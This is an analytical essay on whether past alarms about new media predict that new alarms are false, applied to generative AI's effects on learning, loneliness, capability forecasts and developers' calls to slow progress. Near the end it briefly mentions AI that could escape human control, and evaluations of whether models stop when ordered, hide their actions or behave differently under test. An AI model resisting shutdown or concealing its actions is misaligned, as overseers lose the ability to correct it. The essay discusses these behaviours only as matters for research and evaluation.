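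2. Those alarms were false.
3. The new alarm resembles them.
4. So the new alarm is probably false.

The first premise is true, but the other two are much weaker. Some popular examples are unreliable, such as a widely shared complaint about the young falsely attributed to Plato, but Gray's *A Brief History of Moral Panics Concerning Kids and Their Chosen Media* lists well-documented cases from the past two centuries, starting with the cheap fiction that working-class children bought in Victorian Britain.

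### Whether the old alarms were false

Business Post's *Don't panic* states the second premise flatly. It lists radio, television, rock 'n' roll, violent videos and social media, and says there "was and is no evidence" that they damage society. This is wrong about television, which lowered turnout in American midterm elections. There is little evidence of any kind about radio drama.

The blogger algon33 argues in *The Doomers Were Right* (October 2025) that many of the warnings people now laugh at came true. Machines put textile workers out of work, and books made people value memorising less. Later generations stopped minding, and few people today miss reciting long poems or singing together in the evening, but their ancestors might have thought life without these impoverished. The blogger concedes that the benefits of these changes outweighed the losses and that the warnings got many details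 wrong.

The blogger overstates one example by saying that television and the Internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works. The evidence mainly shows that people read less for pleasure. The general point is still sound, because a warning can correctly predict a change even if later readers reject its judgement of that change. People who call the weavers' fears false usually mean that mechanised weaving was worth it, though the weavers who lost their jobs might have disagreed.

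The Frailest Thing's *Don't Worry, You'll Get Used To It* makes a similar point about Google Glass, glasses with a small built-in display. If everyone wore them in a few years, people would find the early worries quaint. But they might have dropped a reasonable moral objection because they got used to the glasses, without anyone having answered it. People may also stop worrying because they have used something for years and found no harm in it, so acceptance alone doesn't show why they stopped.

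Acceptance is also hard to predict. The blog quotes Phil Libin, then head of the software company Evernote, who expected that going without such glasses would seem "barbaric" in as little as three years, but most people still don't wear them.

### Warnings that helped to prevent the harm

A warning can also look false because people acted on it. Readers of Astral Codex Ten, a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, gave the examples of the hole in the ozone layer and the Y2K bug, a fault that threatened to make computers misread the year 2000. Governments restricted the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and programmers spent years repairing software, but some people remember both as disasters that experts wrongly predicted.

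The Y2K example is less clear than the ozone one. Another reader had expected serious damage because, by his estimate, about half of small businesses had done nothing to prepare. Very little went wrong, and he still doesn't know why. Software companies may have fixed the programs these businesses used, or the danger may have been smaller than people thought. Anyone whose prediction fails can claim that the warning prevented the harm, but to show that it did, someone has to find a comparable place that ignored the warning.

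Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, give a better-documented example. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites, which preserve bacon, can form cancer-causing chemicals in the body. A ban would have raised the risk of botulism, a rare but often fatal kind of food poisoning. In 1978 the US Department of Agriculture instead told producers to use less nitrite and add a form of vitamin C or a similar chemical. Within a year after monitoring began, nearly all bacon was free of detectable amounts of the harmful chemicals. Two later writers nevertheless called the affair one of the "greatest unfounded health scares of recent times".

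Hansen and Tickner found this example while checking 88 cases that other writers had described as needless regulation of health or environmental risks. They counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if a government had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed with high confidence that the risk did not exist. Four cases qualified:

- the American mass vaccination against swine flu in 1976
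- a warning label on the sweetener saccharin in 1977
- American reluctance to allow the irradiation of food
- a 1971 decision to plant extra corn in case a plant disease returned

About a third of the 88 were real risks, including acid rain and damage to the ozone layer. In another third the evidence was still too uncertain to decide.

Four out of 88 is too low an estimate of how often alarms are false. The fear that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism was false, but Hansen and Tickner left it out of the four because no government had restricted the vaccine. They also took most of their cases from a few books by critics of regulation, so the 88 are not a fair sample of warnings. None of the cases concerns books, films or television. The study is better evidence that people who collect false alarms often include real ones by mistake.

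Many distributors refused to carry horror comics after the 1954 code, so nobody could find out what another ten years of them would have done to children. The later history of comics therefore can't show that the comics Wertham most disliked were harmless.

### Choosing what to compare it with

The third premise is that the new alarm resembles the old ones. A *reference class* is the set of past cases from which someone estimates how likely a new case is to turn out a certain way. For example, an insurer might estimate a driver's accident risk from the records of other drivers in the same city. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, suggest that this estimate might vary by about 20% depending on which records the insurer uses, which is good enough to set a price.

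It is much harder to choose a reference class for a new technology. A new medium looks safe when grouped with novels and comic books, but dangerous when grouped with leaded petrol and tobacco. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) has a chapter on lead in petrol, and most of its case studies describe warnings that people ignored.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no reference class is ever clearly correct and that the choice comes down to intuition. They think no past event is similar enough to human extinction caused by AI to give a useful probability. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, tried several reference classes for that risk and got results from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the false alarm over comic books is also too different from AI extinction to justify a low estimate of the risk.

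*The Outside View isn't magic* explains the term "reference class tennis", which is sometimes used for an argument in which each side insists on its own examples. Neither side's examples are a fair sample in this debate, because people who already know the outcomes mention comics when they want a harmless case and tobacco when they want a harmful one. The Amplifier's *Moral Panics Aplenty* notes that people also compared violent video games to smoking, before researchers found that publication bias had exaggerated the games' effects.

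A fairer method is to choose past cases for comparison by what is supposed to cause the harm, before looking at how those cases turned out. Lead damages a child's brain whatever the child is doing at the time, whereas the effect of an hour of television depends on the programme and on what the child would otherwise have done. For a claim about schoolwork, a new medium therefore has more in common with television than with leaded petrol. Tobacco may be a better comparison for a claim that companies are hiding evidence of harm, because that claim is about how companies behave, not how the product works.

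The right class of past cases can therefore differ from one claim to the next, even when the claims are about the same medium. A narrower class gives closer comparisons but fewer of them. Someone who looks only at media that children use alone, at night and with their friends will find few past cases.

### The coffee comparison

In 2024 Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten to a social-media thread that compared fears of AI with old fears of coffee. According to algon33, the AI scientist Yann LeCun has made the same comparison. Alexander wrote that people have also worried about things that did go wrong, and asked why AI should be like coffee rather than like those. He compared the argument to saying that AI must be a kind of fish because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut are fish.

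Alexander then looked for a more sensible version of the argument. The coffee story might be meant to show that alarms can be wrong, but that only refutes people who are completely certain of disaster, and few are. It might instead be meant to remind readers of many other false alarms. Alexander argued that someone would then have to show that false alarms are more common than dangers people took too lightly, such as tobacco, leaded petrol and the painkiller OxyContin. He thought nobody had done this, and that it might be impossible.

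The coffee story might also be a sample from history. Alexander explained the problem with this by imagining someone who argues that Russia will win its war with Ukraine because it has good tanks. If that person had picked one aspect of the two armies at random, the tanks would be slight evidence. If they had searched for anything that favoured Russia, the tanks would be almost no evidence, since each side is bound to be better at something. People who mention coffee have usually searched for a false alarm in the same way, so their example is almost no evidence that a new alarm is false.

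Alexander admitted that he had once liked a similar argument from his own side, made by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about the dangers of AI. Russell points out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. That story shows only that experts are sometimes wrong when they call something impossible, and in other cases, such as perpetual motion, they have been right.

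It is unclear whether the fears about coffee were false. Monarchs thought coffee houses would lead to revolution, and Alexander notes that people did use them to organise the Glorious Revolution in England and the French Revolution. But coffee houses may have been only a convenient place to meet, since the rebels might have met in taverns instead.

His reply works well against a single example but less well against a long, fairly compiled list. One of his readers also defended a rule that many people seem to use, distrusting threats announced by anyone who gains from being believed. That is sensible as a first reaction, but it applies equally to people who sell the technology and say it is safe. The Frailest Thing's *Borg Complex* (2013) lists commercial self-interest among the reasons people declare resistance to a technology futile, and it counts citing the past only to dismiss present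 concerns as a sign of that attitude.

### Predictions that civilisation will end

Ben Landau-Taylor makes a much better argument for dismissing alarms in *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, April 2026). He considers only predictions that technology will destroy civilisation, and traces them from the end of the First World War. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin said that bombing would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. Later generations expected the end to come from radioactive fallout, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution, nuclear winter and global warming. None of these predictions has come true so far.

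Landau-Taylor also explains why such predictions keep appearing. Careful thinkers describe something that would end civilisation if it went far enough. Some of them then write a vivid scenario in which it happens within a decade or two, and openly admit that the scenario rests on weaker assumptions. Journalists, activists and novelists repeat the scenario without the caveats. The public waits for twenty or thirty years and then loses interest, usually though no one has refuted the original argument. This explanation makes his case stronger than a list of examples would, because it gives a reason to expect false alarms whether or not the danger is real.

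The record is still less informative than it looks. If a prediction of this kind came true, nobody would be left to write about it, so any list of past predictions will contain only failures. Landau-Taylor could answer that partial collapses do leave survivors and have been rarer than the predictions implied. He points out that the Second World War killed about 7% of Europeans, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War in the seventeenth century.

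Whether an alarm counts as false also depends on how much it predicted. Landau-Taylor lists global warming because it has not made the planet uninhabitable, while Hansen and Tickner class it as a real risk because it does serious damage. Both can be right. Baldwin was wrong that bombing would end European civilisation but right that air forces would burn cities. Governments also helped make the pollution prediction fail. Landau-Taylor himself says that most wealthy countries required industry to clean up in the 1970s.

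He thinks each prediction should be judged on its technical merits, and he does not claim that the record settles any particular case. He also thinks technology's power to destroy has grown since 1918. His evidence is a good reason to be sceptical of Sale's forecast that computers would help bring down civilisation, but it has little bearing on whether television makes children read less. Television could have that effect without a chain of unlikely events and without threatening civilisation.

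### How much an alarm is worth as evidence

Suppose that all three premises are roughly true. The conclusion still depends on how often people raise alarms about harmless media and how often they raise them about harmful ones. The rule for combining these figures is Bayes' theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* sets out. For this purpose it says:

chance that a medium is harmful, given an alarm = harmful media that provoke alarm ÷ all media that provoke alarm

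The following figures are invented. Imagine 100 new media, of which 20 do serious harm. If people raise an alarm about 95% of all media, harmful or not, they raise one about 19 of the harmful media and 76 of the harmless ones:

19 ÷ (19 + 76) = 20%

The chance of harm was 20% before anyone heard the alarm and is still 20% afterwards. Fuggetta explains in *Hume's Likelihood Ratios* that evidence is neutral if it is just as likely to appear if a claim is false as if it is true.

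Now suppose that people still raise an alarm about 95% of harmful media but about only half of the harmless ones, which is 40 out of 80:

19 ÷ (19 + 40) = 32%

In this case, the alarm is modest evidence of harm. The absence of alarm would be stronger evidence of safety, because only 1 of the 41 media that caused no alarm would be harmful.

If people raise an alarm about every new medium, the alarm is not evidence that a medium is harmful or that it is safe. "People always panic about new media" is a good reason to ignore the panic, but not a reason to think the medium is safe. An alarm would be evidence of safety only if people raised alarms more often about harmless media than about harmful ones. That could happen if they notice strange new pastimes more readily than gradual harm, but someone would need to show that it does.

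The table adds two more invented cases to the ones above. In each row, 20 of the 100 media are harmful.

| What people observe | How often it happens with harmful media | How often it happens with harmless media | Chance of harm afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| An alarm about nearly everything | 95% | 95% | 20% |
| An alarm that is rarer for harmless media | 95% | 50% | 32% |
| An alarm that is rarer for harmful media | 50% | 95% | 12% |
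| A careful study that finds harm | 80% | 10% | 67% |

The study in the last row is far stronger evidence than any of the alarms because it would rarely find harm in a harmless medium.

Nobody knows which row best describes real alarms. The unfamiliarity that Protzko and Schooler blame would produce alarms about harmful and harmless media alike, but its effect in their survey was small. Landau-Taylor found no popular fear during the Industrial Revolution that technology would end civilisation, so new technology does not always provoke that kind of alarm. To measure the rates, historians would have to list every new medium, including those that drew no complaints, and establish which did harm.

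The past does matter when choosing a figure like the 20% in these examples. If most earlier media did little harm, that is a reason to expect the same of the next one. This reason depends on the effects of those media, so it would be just as good if nobody had ever panicked about them.

There are also too few earlier media to justify much confidence. Suppose that nine had arrived, from the novel to social media, and that all nine had proved harmless. If each new medium had a 28% chance of doing serious harm, the chance of nine harmless ones in a row would be:

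0.72⁹ = 0.05, or about one in twenty

Even a perfect record of nine false alarms could not firmly rule out a chance of about one in four that the tenth is justified. The real record is not perfect, and the media in it differ so much that treating them as nine samples of the same risk makes the record seem more reassuring than it is.

### Errors to check for

The old cases are more useful as a guide to mistakes. They suggest several questions to ask about a new warning:

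- Did the researchers compare users with similar people who did not use the medium? Wertham did not.
- Could children who were already in difficulty have been more drawn to it? Shuttleworth suspected this of frequent filmgoers.
- Does a frightening number describe what people say it describes? Senator Grassley's did not.
- Has someone stretched a small effect on mild behaviour into a large effect on serious behaviour? Centerwall did.
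- Did anyone measure what people would otherwise have done with the time?

Reassuring claims need similar checks. A study may have ended too soon to find a slow effect, or its average may hide a loss among a few children. A medium may also seem harmless because nobody has studied it. When a promoter promises large benefits, readers can ask whether anyone has compared users with non-users.

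## Whether criticism of generative AI repeats the pattern

Generative AI is software that produces text, pictures or music in response to a request. Most people first met it through ChatGPT, a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. Critics have since claimed that it makes people think less, that it harms lonely and vulnerable users, that it does not work, and that it could escape human control. Each claim has to be judged separately, because a study of homework, for example, cannot show whether engineers will keep control of a machine. Whether the public panicked is also a separate question from whether these claims are true.

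### The case for calling it a panic

In *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, written in 2023 for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Grady and Castro argued that criticism of generative AI repeats the pattern of earlier panics. They described a cycle in which people trust a new technology, then panic, then calm down and finally move on, and they placed generative AI in the rising panic. Their earlier examples include 1920s American headlines that blamed jazz records for suicide and murder, and a Heidelberg physician who blamed the jazz age for tooth decay. They advised governments to pass no laws aimed at generative AI until the cycle had reached its last stage.

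Some of their corrections were fair. One news site announced that AI would affect the jobs of 80% of American workers, but the research behind the headline found that about 80% could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected.

Grady and Castro's advice to wait is weaker, and one of their own examples counts against it. American musicians feared that records would put them out of work, and in 1942 their union stopped its members from recording. It lifted the ban only in return for royalties. The fear faded partly because musicians had acted on it, and Grady and Castro accept that societies often adapt in ways that reduce a risk. A government that waits until people have calmed down gives up one way of adapting. Their cycle, like Orben's, cannot show whether an alarm is justified.

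### Public opinion in the first year

Dubèl and colleagues looked for signs of a panic in the Netherlands. They collected 2,056 articles about ChatGPT published by eleven Dutch newspapers and news sites between January and October 2023, and used software to rate each sentence that mentioned ChatGPT as positive, negative or neutral. They also surveyed a panel of Dutch adults four times over the same months, starting with 1,212 people and ending with 750. If a panic was growing, both the articles and the survey answers should have become more negative.

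Neither news coverage of ChatGPT nor public opinion of it became more negative as more people heard of it. The share of respondents who had heard of ChatGPT rose from 56% to 88%, but the overall tone of the coverage hardly changed, and the share of negative sentences fell a little. On a scale from 1 (worse) to 7 (better), respondents rated ChatGPT's effect on society at an average of 3.58 in the first survey and 3.59 in the last, leaning slightly towards "worse" throughout. Those who followed the news more closely heard of ChatGPT sooner, but the tone of the outlets they used made no detectable difference to their opinions.

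Dubèl and colleagues offer three explanations:

- ChatGPT may be unlike earlier media, because people expected it to affect skilled workers more than children or other vulnerable groups.
- Journalists and governments may have learned to respond to new technology more calmly.
- The panic may not have started yet, because few children were using chatbots in 2023.

The study's findings are limited because it did not count articles that warned about AI without mentioning ChatGPT, and its average respondent was over 50. They may also not apply outside the Netherlands. Pew Research Center polls found that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023 and was still 50% in 2025. Dutch opinion stayed level during the months when American concern rose, although Pew asked about AI in general.

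Some American schools reacted more sharply. New York City's school system blocked ChatGPT on its devices and networks in January 2023, mainly over fears of cheating and lost learning, and lifted the block in May. The chancellor, David Banks, then attributed the original decision to "knee-jerk fear". The quick reversal shows that the ban was unpopular or useless, but not that the fears behind it were a panic. Pupils could still use ChatGPT at home, where they did their homework.

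Later events fit the third explanation better than the second. As more teenagers used chatbots, the complaints turned to children, and in October 2025 California passed a law on companion chatbots. By late 2026 there was plenty of public alarm, but still not the broad agreement that a moral panic requires. Curi (2026) reported in *Washington's message to AI execs* that politicians had come to see AI company leaders as a political liability. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the alarm a political ploy (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). The concern has also lasted four years, so it is not very volatile.

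### Thinking and learning with a chatbot

The best-known evidence that AI makes people think less is weak. *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna and colleagues, 2025), a study from the MIT Media Lab, recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connections between brain regions. After the first essay, 83% of that group could not correctly quote a sentence they had just written, compared with 11% in each of the other groups.

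Critics objected to the small sample and to the team's analysis of the recordings. A simpler problem is that people naturally use less effort while a machine writes their essay, which does not show a lasting effect. To test for one, the researchers had to see how people wrote afterwards without help, and only 18 participants came back for that session. The quotation result is more useful, because it suggests that people learn little from an essay they did not write.

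Larger trials have tested learning directly. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave Turkish high school pupils access to GPT-4, the model then behind ChatGPT, while they practised mathematics. Among about 1,000 pupils, those with unrestricted access did 48% better in practice than a comparison group with no AI, but 17% worse in an exam taken without it, according to the summary in *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026). Another group used a version that gave hints prepared by teachers and withheld the answers. Those pupils did even better in practice and scored about the same as the comparison group in the exam.

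A carefully designed AI tutor can do better still. Kestin and colleagues (2025) taught 194 Harvard physics students one topic with an AI tutor and another in a class built around group problem-solving. Students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, and in less time. But they had only one lesson of each kind and took each test right after the lesson, so the trial doesn't show how much they would remember at the end of term.

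Most students use an ordinary chatbot and decide for themselves what to ask it. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, tested that situation with 211 American undergraduates. Each student had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. The researchers allowed AI in randomly chosen rooms and forbade it in the others. All the students then took a test without help, and another about a week later.

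Students with access to AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher in the first test and 0.21 higher in the second. A gain of 0.28 would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. Only about 70% of those with access used it, so the gain for an actual user was probably larger:

effect of using AI = effect of access ÷ share who used it = 0.28 ÷ 0.70 = 0.40 SD

This correction assumes that access had no effect on students who didn't use it. The gain was also small in absolute terms. The groups differed by about a third of a question on the first test, which had only five questions.

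Contractor and Reyes think the gains depend on how students used the chatbot. Most asked it to explain things, and they still had an advantage a week later. Students who had it write for them handed in better essays, but lost their advantage when they wrote unaided. This fits the results from Turkey, but it is based on only about seven students, the 9% of roughly 74 AI users who relied on it purely to do the work. They also chose to use it that way, and may have cared less about the subject from the start.

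### The minutes that students save

The undergraduates in that trial also had good reasons to learn: someone was watching them, they knew a test was coming, and their payment depended on the results. Both groups studied for about the same time, whereas a student with a chatbot at home can finish early and do something else.

Rismanchian and colleagues used records from ALEKS, an online mathematics program that millions of American students use, to look for signs that students were using AI to avoid work. They compared word problems, which a student can copy into a chatbot and paste back the answer to in seconds, with problems that involve moving points on a graph, which were much harder to give to a chatbot. If students were avoiding work this way, the time they spent on word problems should have fallen after ChatGPT appeared, but not the time they spent on graph problems.

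The table shows the change in time spent on word problems, compared with graph problems, over nearly three years after ChatGPT's release.

| Students | Change in study time |
|---|---|
| Grade 5 | No clear change |
| Middle school | −9% |
| High school | −31% |
| College | −27% |

The researchers then turned to placement tests, which decide which mathematics course new college students may take. When a supervisor was present, students took as long over word problems as before, so they had not simply become quicker at them. But their odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If 60% would otherwise have got it right, the new figure would be:

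odds before = 0.60 ÷ 0.40 = 1.5

odds after = 1.5 × 0.75 = 1.125

share correct = 1.125 ÷ 2.125 = 53%

In unsupervised tests, the odds of a correct answer rose by 85%. Outside help seems to be the only plausible reason students would get better at word problems when unsupervised and worse when supervised.

The loss of learning is less certain than the loss of study time. The estimate is based on 6,698 answers, and the data are consistent with the odds falling by anywhere from 2% to 44%. The students whose study time fell were not the ones who took the tests, and nobody recorded who had used AI. The test records begin in 2020, so most of the period they cover before ChatGPT was during the pandemic. Four of the researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS and has a commercial interest in students doing its exercises themselves.

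Contractor and Reyes's result does not contradict this one, because they measured learning in a fixed time and Rismanchian and colleagues measured what happened when students could stop. Suppose that a chatbot makes each minute of study 10% more productive, an invented figure, and that students then study for 27% less time:

learning = time × learning per minute = 0.73 × 1.10 = 0.80

They would learn a fifth less, even though the chatbot had helped them in every minute they used it. Whether that is a loss overall depends on what they do with the time they save, which none of these researchers measured. Critics of television worried that a pastime would take up the hours for homework, whereas AI may reduce the time homework itself takes.

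Studies of adults also have mixed results. Contractor and Reyes describe one in which programmers who used AI to learn unfamiliar software did substantially worse on a later test without it. In another, experienced patent lawyers wrote better unaided after working with an AI assistant, but junior lawyers did not. In *Do Gains from Generative AI–Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?*, Akgun and Toker (2026) followed undergraduates for seven weeks and found that lasting gains depended on how the students continued to study.

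The claim about the medium, that using AI makes people think less whatever they use it for, is overstated, since the Harvard and Middlebury College students learned more with it. The claim about content, that people learn less when they let AI do the work they were supposed to learn from, has good support. The schools that banned ChatGPT in 2023 were therefore worried about a real problem, even if blocking it on their own networks was a poor remedy. No trial has yet run long enough to show whether years of use weaken a person's ability to reason.

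### Lonely and vulnerable users

Winn objected to television because it was one-way, but a chatbot responds to its users, retains what they have told it and is available at any hour. Critics fear that some people will come to prefer it to human company, or that it will agree with them when they are in danger.

The largest trial of this kind lasted four weeks and involved 981 adults. Fang and colleagues (2025), from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, asked them to use ChatGPT every day and randomly varied whether they typed or spoke to it and whether they talked about personal matters. People who used it longer each day were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people and depended on it more.

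But the researchers did not decide how long each person used the chatbot, so lonely people may have chosen to talk to it more. Everyone in the trial had the chatbot, so the trial could not show whether people would have been better off without one. The study of Pittsburgh families who went online in the 1990s had the same weakness, and its alarming result faded. In shorter experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness immediately afterwards about as much as talking to another person did. A companion could still do harm over a year even if it relieves loneliness for an evening. Nobody has run the trial that would test this, in which some people would go without a companion for many months.

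The most serious allegations concern suicide. In 2023, Grady and Castro criticised a Belgian newspaper for implying that a chatbot had contributed to a man's death, and compared the report to nineteenth-century claims that novels drove girls to suicide. They were right that one death after chatbot use does not prove that the chatbot caused it. But the comparison is poor because a chatbot, unlike a novel, can respond to a particular person's despair. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old Californian sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son to kill himself. OpenAI denied responsibility. Investigators can at least read such conversations, which would show how the chatbot responded and whether it urged the user to get help.

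This is mostly a claim about content, since a company can change how its chatbot responds to someone in distress. The claim that chatbots make people generally lonelier remains untested. Chatbots could plausibly do serious harm to a few vulnerable users, but a trial of 981 adults would probably miss harm that rare, and the trial included no children.

### Sceptics who said it would not work

The claim that AI does not work concerns what the machine can do, not its effect on people, so it is neither a medium claim nor a content claim. It resembles Stoll's forecasts about the Internet. The newsletter *Understanding AI* describes sceptics who think AI is practically useless. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor formerly called their newsletter *AI Snake Oil*, which echoes the title of Stoll's book.

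In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and concluded that nearly everyone had expected too little. The general public and superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting world events, did worst. AI experts were closer but still too cautious.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
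|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI can complete four times out of five | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
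| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd's own forecasts in the table were more optimistic than most people's. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few to predict the advance in mathematics. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, called the prediction "pure fantasy".

Grady and Castro made a similar mistake from the other side of the argument. In 2023 they tried to calm people by saying that chatbots merely parroted what others had written and so could not really learn chemistry. Software that solves problems no human had solved is doing more than parroting, so readers who were reassured by the machines' limits now have less reason to be.

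Stoll and the AI sceptics both judge a technology by its present faults. In 1995 Stoll could not find the date of a battle online, and in 2023 sceptics collected chatbots' mistakes. These defects were real, but neither Stoll nor the sceptics had a method for judging how quickly engineers would fix them. The sceptics of 2026 have less excuse than Stoll did, because they can observe a product that more than 900 million people use every week, according to OpenAI figures cited by Contractor and Reyes.

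Enthusiasts have also been wrong. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) follows eleven predictions, of which five had come due by September. Four had failed, including one that AI would make radiologists obsolete and another that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The fifth, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, came true. The site picks the most prominent predictions, which are probably bolder than average. Its results fit Todd's finding that company leaders were somewhat too optimistic, and that what they promised within six months usually took six to eighteen.

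Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, has admitted that he was wrong about radiologists' jobs, and Bolt (2026), in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong*, uses this to argue that fears about AI are overblown. One failed forecast about one profession is weak evidence for that, but Todd agrees that AI has not yet had large effects on employment or economic growth. AI can be very capable while most people's work goes on much as before. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, have moved closer to this position. They renamed their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* and explained that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

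The general claim that AI does not work is therefore false, but the narrower claim that its economic effects would arrive more slowly than its promoters said has held up so far.

### Warnings from the people who build it

Many of the people who give the most serious warnings about AI are building the systems, whereas television executives did not warn the public about television. Among the computer critics, Weizenbaum was unusual in warning about a kind of program he had written himself.

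In July 2026 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures on 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later reached 1,171. The signers, who included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, feared that AI would soon automate AI research, and that its abilities might then grow faster than anyone's understanding of it. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing down, but not to slow AI down immediately. They wanted an international effort because no company or country wants to slow down alone. Teenagers who would like to leave social media have the same problem, because they don't want to be the only ones to leave.

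Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, signed the letter and then went further. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on safety could keep up. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, list his main proposals:

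- Companies would have to assess the risks of their models and submit to independent audits.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one.
- The government could block a model's training or release.

He still opposes a general pause, which he considers impossible to achieve and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

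On the day Amodei published his outline, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. VandeHei and Allen also report that many employees at both companies think their strongest unreleased models are not safe to release.

### The charge of self-interest

Sacks replied that Amodei's plan was "regulatory capture", which means using regulation to protect the companies it is supposed to control. Audits and evaluators cost about the same for a small company as for a large one, so a law requiring them could ruin Anthropic's smaller rivals while barely affecting Anthropic. Hallas reported that Sacks had suggested in September that an Anthropic researcher's resignation, which set off the new calls for reform, was "orchestrated". *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) says the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic.

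The charge has some merit. A warning that a product may be too powerful to control also advertises its power, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. But Karpf draws a different conclusion from Sacks. He agrees that competition is pushing companies towards danger, and objects to letting the industry police itself.

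The charge does not fit some of the proposals well. A wait of two or three months would most hurt a company that uses its own models to build better ones, and a government with the power to block releases could block Anthropic's. Amodei's outline concerns the most advanced models, and if it left out the small custom models that Sacks has in mind, their makers would have no compliance costs. A leading company might still welcome a wait that applied to everyone, because rivals would find it harder to overtake that company.

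Actions that cost money are better evidence of sincerity than essays. VandeHei and Allen report that Anthropic had postponed some releases and delayed training its next model by six weeks. The delays had a real cost, but a small one for a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue. Sincere people can also be mistaken. Wertham, for example, seems to have believed that comic books ruined children.

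Even if Sacks is right about motives, the danger could still be real. His argument shows only that a warning from Amodei is weaker evidence than the same warning from someone with nothing to gain. Claims by investors and companies that profit from fewer rules are weaker evidence for the same reason. This concern applies less to ordinary employees who sign a letter that could slow down their employer, although they may share their company's view of its own importance.

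The developers make different kinds of claims. Amodei says the risk of disaster depends on how companies train, test and restrain their systems, and he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds. This is close to a content claim. Altman and Brockman wrote that even with perfectly designed AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". This is a medium claim, because better design would not remove the danger.

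Neither claim has been tested on catastrophe. Todd's scores are a reason to take the developers seriously when they predict what AI will be able to do, but the scores do not measure how well they predict its dangers. For example, Anthropic disclosed in November that its unreleased models had found a new attack on the mathematics behind recent encryption standards. Cryptographers were alarmed, although the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power. The discovery is evidence that the systems are powerful, but it does not show whether people can control them. The failed predictions that technology would end civilisation are a reason for doubt, but neither they nor the story about coffee can establish how these machines behave.

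Researchers could settle parts of the dispute without waiting for a disaster. They can check whether a model stops when ordered to, hides its actions, or behaves differently when it detects a test. If evaluators had full access to the companies' unreleased models and published the results, readers would not have to guess at Amodei's or Sacks's motives.
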